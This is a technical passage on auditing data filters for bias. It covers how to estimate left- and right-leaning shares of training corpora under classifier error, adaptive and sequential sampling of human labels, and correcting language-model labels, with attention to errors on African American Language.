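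Each group of annotators must label both the AAL and the comparison texts. Dorn and colleagues report that one emotion classifier wrongly detected anger in 60% of tweets with many AAL features and 25% of the others. But only AAL speakers, usually two per tweet, determined the labels for the first set, while all 12 annotators contributed to the labels for the second. Part of the 35-point gap may therefore come from the difference in annotators.

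## How do these designs work for political communities?

Text from political communities is far more common on the web than AAL, but auditors have more trouble deciding which documents belong to which side. One classifier labeled about 2% of the documents in a recent corpus as right-leaning, some 40 times the share of AAL in the example corpus. Suppose a filter wrongly removes 10% of acceptable right-leaning documents and 5% of acceptable left-leaning ones. To detect this difference with 80% power, an auditor needs about 370 acceptable right-leaning texts and 650 acceptable left-leaning ones. A simple random sample of 17,000 documents would contain that many if nearly all the texts on each side were acceptable. Reading the sample would cost about $13,000 at the wage and speed assumed earlier, compared with $580,000 for a similar test on AAL.

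### What makes a document left- or right-leaning?

Political viewpoint has no list of identifying features comparable to the grammatical features linguists can list for AAL, and professional raters disagree about it. Hernandes and Corsi (2024), in *LLMs Left, right, and center*, give the example of The Economist. Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news outlets, places it in the centre, two rival services place it slightly to the left, and GPT-4 rated it centre-right. Across all outlets, GPT-4's ratings correlated with those of Media Bias/Fact Check at 0.89, but agreement was weaker outside English-speaking countries.

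Volf and Simko (2025), in *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, point out that one text can support the left on one topic and the right on another. They gathered 12 public datasets for training classifiers of political leaning, and all 12 use American categories, in which "left" mostly means liberal or Democratic. A British Conservative's defence of the National Health Service could count as left-leaning by that standard. An auditor therefore has to name the country and the issues before defining strata.

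### Counting political documents in training data

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) drew random samples from five training datasets and processed a sixth in full, leaving out code, mathematics and non-English text. Two mid-sized language models labelled each document left, right or neutral, where "neutral" included everything non-political or centrist. If one model labelled a document neutral and the other labelled it left or right, the researchers used the left or right label. If one chose left and the other right, they used the label from Gemma, one of the two models. The table gives the results from the paper's 2026 revision.

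| Dataset | Documents | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (main training corpus of the Olmo 3 model) | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 (1.73 to 1.82) |
| Dolmino 3 (smaller, more filtered, used later in training) | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 (1.59 to 1.73) |
| RefinedWeb | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 (2.17 to 2.38) |
| The Pile | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 (2.45 to 2.66) |
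| Olmo 3 example answers for fine-tuning | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 (5.75 to 6.90) |
| Olmo 3 preference data for fine-tuning | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 (4.17 to 4.80) |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. Ceron and colleagues also compared the positions in the data with those of the models trained on it, across eight policy issues such as migration and welfare, and found an average correlation of 0.88. This is weak evidence that the data shaped the models, because each correlation is calculated from only eight points. The four pre-training corpora also correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, so a model would probably match a corpus it had never seen almost as well as the one it was trained on.

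### Correcting the ratio for classifier error

The interval of 1.73 to 1.82 for the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents shows how much the ratio would vary if the classifier labelled another random sample of the same size. The two counts alone (18,196 left and 10,260 right) give the same range. The interval comes from resampling the documents with their labels fixed, so it does not account for classifier error. If the classifier missed half of all left-leaning documents, the interval would be wrong by a factor of two but hardly any wider.

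The classifier does miss more on the left. Ceron and colleagues tested it on 2,923 American news articles that people had labelled. It found 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones, and labelled most of the others neutral. They acknowledge that the left-leaning share of the training data may therefore be too low. Dividing each observed share by its recall gives

(3.84% / 0.59) / (2.17% / 0.75) = 6.5% / 2.9% ≈ 2.25,

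which lies far outside the published interval.

That adjustment assumes that the classifier never labels a neutral document left or right, but it did so for 14% of the neutral news articles. Its false alarm rate must be much lower in Dolma 3, where it labelled just 6% of the corpus as partisan. At a 14% rate, a corpus with no partisan documents would appear to be 14% partisan, and adding partisan documents would raise the figure. The rate is presumably lower because most web pages have nothing to do with politics. Recall could differ just as much between news and Dolma 3. Volf and Simko found that existing classifiers of political leaning do poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

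Small false alarm rates still matter because about nine in ten documents are neutral. Let *L*, *R* and *N* be the true shares of left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral documents, and let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the shares of neutral documents that the classifier wrongly labels left and right. Ignoring documents that it puts on the opposite side,

3.84% = 0.59 × *L* + *e*₁ × *N* and 2.17% = 0.75 × *R* + *e*₂ × *N*.

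Each row below solves these equations for a different pair of invented false alarm rates, so all four fit the observed counts exactly.

| Neutral documents labelled left | Neutral documents labelled right | True left share | True right share | True ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 6.5% | 2.9% | 2.25 |
| 1% | 1% | 4.9% | 1.6% | 3.0 |
| 2% | 0.5% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.5 |
| 3% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 2.3% | 0.7 |

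The last row is unlikely, since the classifier would have to make six times as many false alarms on the left as on the right. But a true ratio anywhere from 1.5 to 3 is quite plausible. Ceron and colleagues deliberately favoured recall over precision because a later step, which classifies positions on policy issues, could remove false alarms. The left-to-right ratio comes from the labels before that step.

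### A validation set chosen by similarity

Ceron and colleagues also tested the classifier on documents from the training data. A random 200 documents would have included only about four right-leaning ones, so they searched for political text. They embedded policy statements from voting-advice websites alongside the documents, and kept documents within a set distance of the statements for an issue. Two annotators labelled 200 of these for their positions on the eight issues. Agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.89 on environmental protection to 0.48 on restrictive financial policy. By these labels, 81 documents were left-leaning and 64 were right-leaning.

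On these, the classifier's recall was 81% for the left and 89% for the right. Using those values instead of the ones from news lowers the ratio from 2.25 to 1.95. The Wilson intervals (72% to 88% and 79% to 95%) overlap, so this set alone does not show that recall differs between the sides.

The search found political text efficiently, but it did not give the documents known inclusion probabilities, so an auditor cannot weight them to represent the corpus. The estimated recall is probably too high, because documents that closely resemble policy statements are likely to contain explicit positions. Ceron and colleagues also dropped neutral documents and those that leaned left on one issue and right on another, so the set provides no estimate of *e*₁ or *e*₂, on which the ratio depends heavily.

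### A labelled sample that would settle the ratio

The two-phase design described earlier would solve this. The first phase is complete because the 473,837 documents are a random sample that already has classifier labels. In the second phase, people would label random documents from each of the classifier's three groups. The last two columns show what they would find on average if the second row of the previous table were correct.

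| Classifier's label | Documents | Documents people label | Weight | Truly left | Truly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 18,196 | 500 | 36.4 | 378 | 0 |
| Right | 10,260 | 500 | 20.5 | 0 | 285 |
| Neutral | 445,381 | 5,000 | 89.1 | 107 | 22 |

The weighted totals are about 23,300 left-leaning and 7,800 right-leaning documents, a ratio of 3.0. The 95% interval would extend about 15% either way, which is narrow enough to distinguish 3.0 from 2.25 or 1.5. A simple random sample of 6,000 documents would give a margin of about 23%. Most of the labels go to the neutral group because it holds 94% of the documents, and much of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 22 right-leaning documents found there. At the earlier wage and reading speed, the labels would cost $4,500.

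As in a dialect audit, annotators should not see the classifier's label. Where possible, the auditor should also hide the outlet's name from them. Replacing human annotators with language models is risky here. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, used language models to repeat an experiment on whether naming a party changes how people judge a political statement. People had shown bias only towards extreme parties, but the models also showed it towards centre-left and centre-right parties.

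### Lists of outlets

An auditor can label websites instead of classifying text. Ceron and colleagues did this to check their ratio. They classed each of the 94 outlets in their labelled news data as left-leaning if more of its articles leaned left than right. Documents from the 74 left-leaning outlets made up 1.09% of Dolma 3, and those from the 20 right-leaning outlets made up 0.20%, a ratio of about 5.5.

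This check agrees with the classifier on the direction of the gap but not on its size. It also depends partly on the classifier, although Ceron and colleagues call it classifier-free. In their appendix, they restrict it to documents that the classifier had labelled left or right. The outlet list contains almost four left-leaning outlets for every right-leaning one.

Hernandes and Corsi note that Media Bias/Fact Check, by contrast, rates more right-wing than left-wing outlets because users mostly request ratings of right-leaning sites. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) applied its ratings to the 2025 release of FineWeb and reported 24.8% hyperpartisan right content and 22.4% hyperpartisan left. The paper does not make clear what total these percentages are based on, and FineWeb is a different corpus. Still, the choice of list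 may determine which side appears larger.

A few outlets can also dominate a list. Ceron and colleagues accounted for this with a cluster bootstrap over websites. The gap between left- and right-leaning outlets in Dolma 3 was 0.89 percentage points, with a one-sided 95% lower bound of 0.52. Treating the documents as independent would have put the bound at 0.86. The bootstrap assumes the outlets' labels are correct, so even the wider margin doesn't include uncertainty about the list.

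How well an outlet's label fits its articles depends on how the articles were chosen. *We Can Detect Your Bias* (Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues, 2020) compared outlet labels with article labels for 34,737 articles and found a mismatch in only 3.11%. But editors had picked those articles to represent the left, centre and right on political topics. *Context in Informational Bias Detection* (2020) reports that Fox News, the New York Times and HuffPost each published many centrist articles. In a web crawl, much of a partisan outlet's output isn't political. Volf and Simko ran a political-content classifier on news articles from Common Crawl that had inherited their outlets' labels. The classifier labelled only 33% as political, and a manual check confirmed that most of the rest were not.

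A text classifier trained on outlet labels inherits these errors and may also learn to recognise the outlets. Baly and colleagues therefore removed outlet and author names and tested their models on 12 outlets absent from the training data. An auditor should test a viewpoint screener the same way, because most documents in a web corpus come from sites that have no outlet label.

Some outlets also keep their text out of the corpus by blocking crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 58.0% of politically neutral news outlets blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. When they instead classified websites by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared their links, far-left and far-right sites blocked it about equally often (7.3% and 7.0%). An audit of a filter cannot detect this loss, because the blocked text never enters the sampling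 frame.

### Topics and smaller communities

Topic is mainly a source of confusion in a dialect audit, but in a political audit it is partly what distinguishes the communities. Ceron and colleagues found that the two sides shared many topics, but some left-leaning documents dealt with renewable energy and minority rights, and some right-leaning ones with Christianity, taxation and gun laws.

Quality filters score some topics much higher than others. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) scored 20,000 documents from each of 26 subject areas with the FineWeb-Edu filter and found that filtering at its usual thresholds overrepresents some subjects. Style also affects the scores, since rewriting documents to resemble Wikipedia raised their average from 1.19 to 1.49.

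A filter can have different error rates for the political left and right simply because they write about different topics. For example, suppose a filter wrongly removes 10% of acceptable pages about religion and 2% of those about energy, whatever their viewpoint. If 60% of the right's acceptable pages and 20% of the left's are about religion, and the rest are about energy, the false positive rate is 6.8% for the right and 3.6% for the left. Within each topic there is no gap. The auditor should report both the overall and within-topic comparisons, because the right does lose a larger share of its acceptable text, but the remedy is to change how the filter treats religion.

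To compare documents within topics, the auditor needs a topic label for each document. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) provides small classifiers that assign each web page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, such as academic writing or tutorials. Topic and format are nearly independent, so an auditor can use both. Crossing all the topics and formats with viewpoint would create too many strata, but a few broad groups, such as political news, political forums and everything else, would be manageable.

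Rarity is again a problem for communities smaller than "left" and "right". In the RefinedWeb sample, Ceron and colleagues' classifier of policy positions found 234 documents that supported restricting migration, or 0.12%. A random sample would need about 235,000 documents to contain 283 of them, the number needed to tell a 10% error rate from a 5% one when comparison text is unlimited. The auditor would have to screen for these documents and oversample them, as for AAL.

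A left-right classifier may be a poor screener for groups that want both less immigration and more generous welfare, because they fit neither side. Ceron and colleagues excluded documents with such mixed positions from their test of the classifier. An auditor interested in these groups should build strata from positions on individual issues and also sample the documents that the classifier labels neutral.

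### Is there evidence that filters err by viewpoint?

There is very little evidence on how these designs work for political communities. None of the studies in this section uses human labels to compare a corpus filter's false positive or false negative rates on left- and right-leaning documents. The ratios of left- to right-leaning documents in Dolma 3 don't provide these error rates, because they describe text that has already passed the filters. Ceron and colleagues suggest that filtering barely changes a corpus's political orientation, since differently filtered corpora agree on most issues. But without the ratio in the unfiltered crawl, we can't tell how much the filters removed from each side.

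The closest example for quality filters is *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022). They rebuilt the filter used for GPT-3, which favours text resembling Wikipedia, books and popular web articles, and ran it on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. In one regression across 968 schools, a county with a Republican vote share 10 points higher had an average score about 1.1 points lower (out of 100), after controlling for home values, education and rurality. A difference in scores doesn't by itself show classifier error, and the vote share describes the county's adults, not the students who wrote the articles. Adding vote share to the regression also shrank the effect of rurality from −0.069 to −0.021, so the two are hard to separate. Gururangan and colleagues considered wealth and geography more plausible explanations than politics and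 left vote share out of their main model.

The evidence on toxicity again consists mostly of classifier scores. *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* (2026) found that right-leaning posts scored as more toxic on several issues, most of all foreign policy. Without gold labels, the difference could come from the posts or from classifier error. *Grievance Politics vs. Policy Debates* (2026), which compares conservative communities on Truth Social and Reddit, argues that any classifier bias is shared because the same classifier scored every post. But the dialect studies show that a single classifier can err more on one group's writing than on another's. Assuming shared bias is safer among conservative communities than between left and right.

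Studies of content moderation offer a better comparison. According to *Asymmetric Dynamics of Partisan Warriors in YouTube Comments* (2026), Jiang, Robertson and Wilson found in 2020 that moderators removed more conservative content, but that their decisions were generally unbiased after controlling for hate speech and extremeness. This resembles the distinction between removal rates and error rates, but the finding about bias depends on measuring hate speech accurately, and moderating a platform is a different task from filtering a corpus.

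Filters based on language models may create new risks. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) gave models political personas and asked them to detect hate speech. With a left-wing persona, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model flagged 69.6% of the content aimed at liberals and 53.9% of the content aimed at conservatives. With a right-wing persona, the figures were 51.0% and 61.6%. A filter's instructions could therefore shift its errors from one side to the other, although few developers would assign it a persona. Some safety models also flag content for being politically sensitive. Stranisci and colleagues found that, among sentences no pretraining filter had flagged, 22.8% of the unsafe verdicts from Alibaba's guardrail Qwen3Guard were for such content.

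An audit of these errors could use the same design as a dialect audit but stratify texts by estimated viewpoint. Annotators from both parties should label every text, because their standards may differ. In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023), Republicans marked 94% of comments containing a common swear word as offensive, while Democrats marked 88%.

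## Can adaptive sampling or AI labels reduce the human labelling needed?

Both can, but an audit still needs human labels from the community. Adaptive sampling, which moves the budget between strata as results arrive, usually saves a modest share of the labels. A language model's labels can save more if the model is accurate on the community's writing.

### Moving the budget as labels come in

Neyman allocation gives more labels to strata with larger standard deviations, but the auditor doesn't know these before labelling starts. An adaptive audit estimates them along the way:

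1. Label a small random pilot in every stratum.
2. Estimate each stratum's variance, *S*ₕ², from the labels so far.
3. Calculate how much one more label in each stratum would improve the final estimate, and label the next document where the improvement is largest.
4. Update the estimates and repeat until the budget runs out.

If *W*ₕ is the stratum's weight in the rate the auditor wants, the stratum contributes *W*ₕ²*S*ₕ²/*n*ₕ to the variance. One more label reduces this by

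*W*ₕ²*S*ₕ²/*n*ₕ − *W*ₕ²*S*ₕ²/(*n*ₕ + 1) = *W*ₕ²*S*ₕ² / (*n*ₕ(*n*ₕ + 1)).

Suppose, for simplicity, that the auditor can sort acceptable AAL texts by how strongly marked they are. As in the earlier example, 55% are strongly marked, and the filter wrongly removes 16% of those and 2.5% of the lightly marked ones. After a pilot of 20 texts from each group, an auditor with accurate variance estimates would spend the next 39 labels on strongly marked texts. By the end of a 400-label audit, about 104 of the labelled texts would be lightly marked. Proportional allocation would need about 15% more labels for the same precision.

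Kumar and Raj compared moving the whole remaining budget once, after the pilot, with moving it in small steps. With a single move on small budgets, a pilot of 10 labels per stratum worked better than one of 5, but 20 was much worse because the pilot used up too much of the budget. Moving the budget in steps lowered the variance by a further 5% to 18% and made the size of the pilot unimportant.

Yu, Zhai and Sra (2019), in *Near Optimal Stratified Sampling*, analysed two adaptive rules. "Explore-then-commit" spreads a fixed part of the budget evenly and then follows the estimated variances. The "upper confidence bound" rule adds a margin to each variance estimate:

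estimated *S*ₕ² + *c* × √(ln *n* / *n*ₕ),

where *n* is the total budget and *c* is a constant. The margin is large for strata with few labels, so the rule keeps sampling them until their variances are better known.

Yu and colleagues proved that, for both rules, the expected variance exceeds the best possible variance by an amount of order *k* × ln *n*/*n*², where *k* is the number of strata. The variance falls more slowly, as 1/*n*, so the excess caused by not knowing the strata's variances becomes negligible in relative terms as the budget grows. They also proved that, in the worst case, no rule can improve on this by more than the logarithmic factor. In their tests on simulated data and an image classifier, the upper confidence bound rule usually did best, and its advantage over random sampling was clearest with few labels.

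### When the pilot finds no errors

An adaptive rule without such a margin can badly underestimate a stratum's error rate. If the filter wrongly removes 2.5% of lightly marked AAL texts, there is a 60% chance that a pilot of 20 will contain no wrongly removed texts. The estimated variance is then zero, so the rule assigns no more labels to that stratum and its estimated error rate stays at 0%. Even if the other stratum's estimate were perfect, the estimated false positive rate for AAL as a whole would be about 8.8% instead of 9.9%. These underestimates don't average out over many audits, because the rule adds labels that correct a pilot with too many errors but adds none after a pilot with no errors. The average estimate for lightly marked texts would be only about half the true rate.

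In *TS-Neyman*, Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026) tested several rules for allocating labels, using a classifier's errors on CivilComments, a public collection of online comments. They split the comments into five strata by the classifier's confidence and began with very small pilots. One rule used the estimated variances without adjustment. Its mean squared error was 1.8 times that of an allocation based on the true variances with 100 labels, and 34 times with 2,000 labels. By then, the rule had assigned 1,506 labels to the least confident stratum, which should have received about 700.

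Their own rule draws each variance at random from the values that fit the data so far, so a poorly sampled stratum can still get more labels. Its error was at most 8% above the ideal allocation's, while the error of equal allocation, which needs no pilot, was at most 21% above it. The adaptive rule therefore saved only about 7% to 14% of the labels compared with equal allocation. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a result by Cai and Rafi that a small pilot can make estimated Neyman allocation less efficient than a balanced one.

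The simplest protection is to set a minimum number of labels per stratum. With at least 100 lightly marked texts, the chance of finding no wrong removals falls from 60% to 8%. The auditor can also add one imaginary error and one imaginary correct decision to each pilot before estimating its variance. After a pilot of 20 texts with no errors, this would give the lightly marked stratum about 127 of the 400 labels, close to the ideal 104.

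Neither remedy is enough for the unflagged stratum in the example corpus. A pilot of 1,000 unflagged documents has an 82% chance of containing no AAL. An auditor who concluded from such a pilot that the stratum had no AAL would stop sampling it, even though it holds 38% of the community's texts.

The auditor must also give the adaptive rule the right target. Yu and colleagues note that ignoring a stratum whose share of the data is around 1/*n* does not affect their guarantee. This makes sense when estimating an overall error rate, but not when auditing a small community. Morikawa and colleagues warn of the same danger and recommend minimum quotas and subgroup measures chosen in advance.

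### Why repeated looks need a sequential test

An adaptive audit produces new results after every round. If the auditor tests after each one and stops as soon as the difference in error rates between AAL and other text is significant, the risk of a false alarm rises, just as it does when testing many communities. If the error rates are equal and the auditor tests at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points, the chance of at least one significant result is about 14%. With ten tests, it is about 19%.

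Sequential tests keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%. In the O'Brien–Fleming design, the auditor fixes the number of looks at the data in advance and sets very strict cut-offs for the early ones. For five looks, the difference must exceed 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04 standard errors in turn, instead of the 1.96 used for a single test.

Distinguishing a 5% error rate from a 10% one takes about 432 acceptable texts per group if the results are tested only once, at the end. Testing up to five times as labels come in raises the maximum to 444, but if the difference is real, the audit can often stop early. It then needs about 350 texts per group on average, nearly a fifth fewer than the single test. If there is no difference, the audit will almost always need the full 444.

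A confidence sequence lets an auditor check the results after every label. It gives one interval for each sample size, and in 95% of audits all of these intervals contain the true value. Each interval is wider than an ordinary confidence interval from the same data. One version of Yu and colleagues' upper confidence bound rule also works without a budget fixed in advance, but their guarantee covers the variance of the estimate, not the rate of false alarms.

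### Correcting a language model's labels

A language model can label far more documents than people can, but its labels contain errors. Prediction-powered inference uses a random sample of human labels to measure those errors and correct for them. If *y* is the human label, *ŷ* the model's label, *N* the number of documents the model labels and *n* the number that people label, then

estimate = (average of *ŷ* over all *N* documents) + (average of *y* − *ŷ* over the *n* documents).

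The first term may be badly biased. But the human-labelled documents are a random sample, so the second term is an unbiased estimate of the model's average error, and adding it removes the bias. When *N* is much larger than *n*, the variance is approximately

Var(*y* − *ŷ*) / *n*, instead of Var(*y*) / *n* for human labels alone.

Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, points out that survey statisticians published the same formula in 1976.

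In the example corpus of 400 million documents, the filter removed 59,480 of the documents that the screener flagged. Suppose a language model labels each of these "yes" if it is an acceptable text in AAL and "no" otherwise. Every correct "yes" marks a document that the filter wrongly removed. The model labels 15% "yes", and people then read a random 500.

| | People say yes | People say no |
|---|---|---|
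| Model says yes | 70 | 5 |
| Model says no | 30 | 395 |

The model missed 30 wrong removals and labelled five correct removals as wrong, so the correction is (30 − 5)/500, or 5 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 20%, or about 11,900 documents. The variance of *y* − *ŷ* is 0.0675, compared with 0.16 for *y*, and the standard error falls from 1.8 points to 1.2. Without the model, people would have to label about 1,190 documents to reach that precision. To calculate the false positive rate, the auditor also needs the number of acceptable AAL texts among the documents the filter kept, which the same method can estimate.

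A poor model can make the estimate worse, because the correction may be noisier than the human labels alone. A later version of the method therefore gives the model's labels a weight, *λ*:

estimate = (average of *y* over the *n*) + *λ* × (average of *ŷ* over the *N* − average of *ŷ* over the *n*).

The best value is Cov(*y*, *ŷ*)/Var(*ŷ*), which is close to 1 for a good model and close to 0 for a useless one. With this value, the number of human labels needed is multiplied by about 1 − *ρ*², where *ρ* is the correlation between the human and model labels. The table shows the effect for four invented models when 20% of the documents are wrongly removed AAL texts.

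| Wrong removals the model finds | Other documents it wrongly reports | Human labels needed, instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 210 |
| 70% | 1.25% | 410 |
| 50% | 5% | 730 |
| 37.5% | 15.6% | 950 |

Without the weight, using the last model would raise the number of labels needed to about 1,560. Dell and Rambachan say a couple of hundred careful human labels are often enough for a yes-or-no question when the model is reasonably accurate.

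The savings are much smaller when AAL texts are very rare. Suppose a model identifies 90% of the AAL texts in the unflagged stratum and wrongly labels only one in a thousand of the other texts as AAL. False positives would outnumber real AAL texts by five to one, and the correction would save only about 14% of the human labels. It would be better to use the model as a second screener and sample heavily from the texts it labels as AAL.

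As with a screener, the model need not be accurate, but people must label a random sample of the documents being studied. If the auditor oversampled some strata, they must apply the usual weights when averaging the errors. The auditor must also keep the model fixed. Mozer notes that companies sometimes update their models without notice, so the errors measured on one version may not apply to labels from the next. If the auditor uses human labels to improve the prompt, they should calculate the correction from different human labels. The correction moves the estimate towards the human labels, so it reproduces any errors those labels share.

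### How language models label dialect text

Several recent studies, using different measures, suggest that language models make more errors on AAL. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* tested 19 models on pairs of messages with the same content in AAL and standard English. On average, the models called the AAL version toxic 9 percentage points more often and angry 15 points more often. The study had no human labels, but if the rewriting preserved the tone, a model that labels the two versions differently must be wrong about one of them.

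Dorn and colleagues, who did use human labels, found that GPT models shared the emotion classifier's tendency to wrongly detect anger in AAL tweets, doing so at more than twice the rate for other tweets. The earlier caveat about the study's annotators applies here too.

Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility, are a particular problem. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested whether moderation systems could recognise them. About 59% of the examples were reclaimed uses, and only two systems were more accurate than always answering "reclaimed". Both had been steered towards the task. *Policy Over Purpose* concludes that the burden falls disproportionately on Black users.

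*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) found that a model called GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for other groups. But that was only 13 errors, eight of them on reclaimed slurs, and the gaps between groups shrank towards zero when the wording was the same. The statements were also not necessarily written in AAL. The result still matters for a dialect audit because natural AAL text may contain more reclaimed slurs.

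As with filters, overall accuracy can hide these errors. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a language model agreed with 86.4% of the human labels. It called 748 harmless samples hateful and 270 hateful ones harmless, but these totals don't show whether it did worse on any dialect. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) similarly describes some multilingual studies that checked their model labellers only on all languages combined.

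Newer models may do better, so an auditor should test the model that will do the labelling. Its accuracy on removed AAL documents matters most. If the model and the filter make errors on the same texts, the model will miss many wrong removals and save few human labels.

### Why the correction must come from the same community

A correction learned from a random sample of the whole corpus mainly reflects the model's errors on non-AAL text. Suppose an auditor is estimating the share of the filter's removals that are wrong in each group. The model's estimate is 18% for both groups, which is 12 points too low for AAL and 2 points too low for other text.

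| | AAL | Other text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| Model's labels alone | 18% | 18% | 0 |
| One correction, from labels that mirror the corpus | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| One correction, with half the labels from each group | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Separate corrections | 30% | 20% | 10 points |

Adding the same correction to both groups can't change the difference between them. Mozer proves this for experiments that compare a treated group with an untreated one. The bias in the difference equals the gap between the model's average errors in the two groups, and more labels do not reduce it. Estimating the correction separately in each group removes the bias.

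The auditor therefore needs enough human labels from AAL texts to measure the model's errors there, however many labels the other text has. If the model's accuracy on AAL matches the first row of the earlier table of invented models, about 210 human labels can replace 1,000. If it matches the third row, the auditor needs about 730, even if the model is nearly perfect on the other text.

The auditor can also combine the correction with stratified sampling. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) estimates a correction within each stratum and assigns more human labels to the strata where the model's errors vary most. Those variances are unknown, so it suggests estimating them from the model's confidence. This carries the same risk as allocating labels by the filter's confidence, so each dialect stratum again needs a minimum number of human labels.

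### Borrowing from related communities

An auditor who studies several dialects may have only a few labels for each. Partial pooling combines each community's result with the average across communities:

pooled estimate = *B* × (community's own estimate) + (1 − *B*) × (average of all communities),

where *B* = *τ*²/(*τ*² + *v*). Here, *v* is the sampling variance of the community's own estimate, and *τ* is the standard deviation of the true rates across communities. A community with few labels has a large *v*, so its estimate moves further towards the average. Separate estimates correspond to a *B* of 1, and a single rate for everyone to a *B* of 0.

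Suppose an audit covers 20 communities whose actual false positive rates average 10%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. One community's actual rate is 18%. The table assumes the auditor knows the average and standard deviation.

| Acceptable texts per community | *B* | Typical error, separate estimates | Typical error, partial pooling | Average pooled estimate where the true rate is 18% |
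|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.31 | 3.0 points | 1.7 points | 12.5% |
| 400 | 0.64 | 1.5 points | 1.2 points | 15.1% |
| 900 | 0.80 | 1.0 points | 0.9 points | 16.4% |

In an invented example, not a published test, partial pooling with 100 texts from each community is on average as precise as separate estimates from about 325 texts each. That would save more than two-thirds of the labels. However, the pooled estimate is too low for the community with the 18% rate. It averages 12.5%, so the community appears to be 2.5 points from the average instead of 8, and the audit may miss the disparity it was meant to find.

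Partial pooling assumes that, before seeing the data, the auditor has no reason to expect any particular community to differ from the others. That assumption is hard to defend for AAL if earlier studies suggest that toxicity filters treat it more harshly than other dialects. The auditor must also estimate *τ* from the results, which is unreliable with only a few communities. Partial pooling can also be applied to the corrections for a language model's errors, but if the model errs unusually often on AAL, pooling makes the correction for AAL too small. When the audit's main question concerns one community, that community's separate estimate should be the main result, even if its interval is wider.
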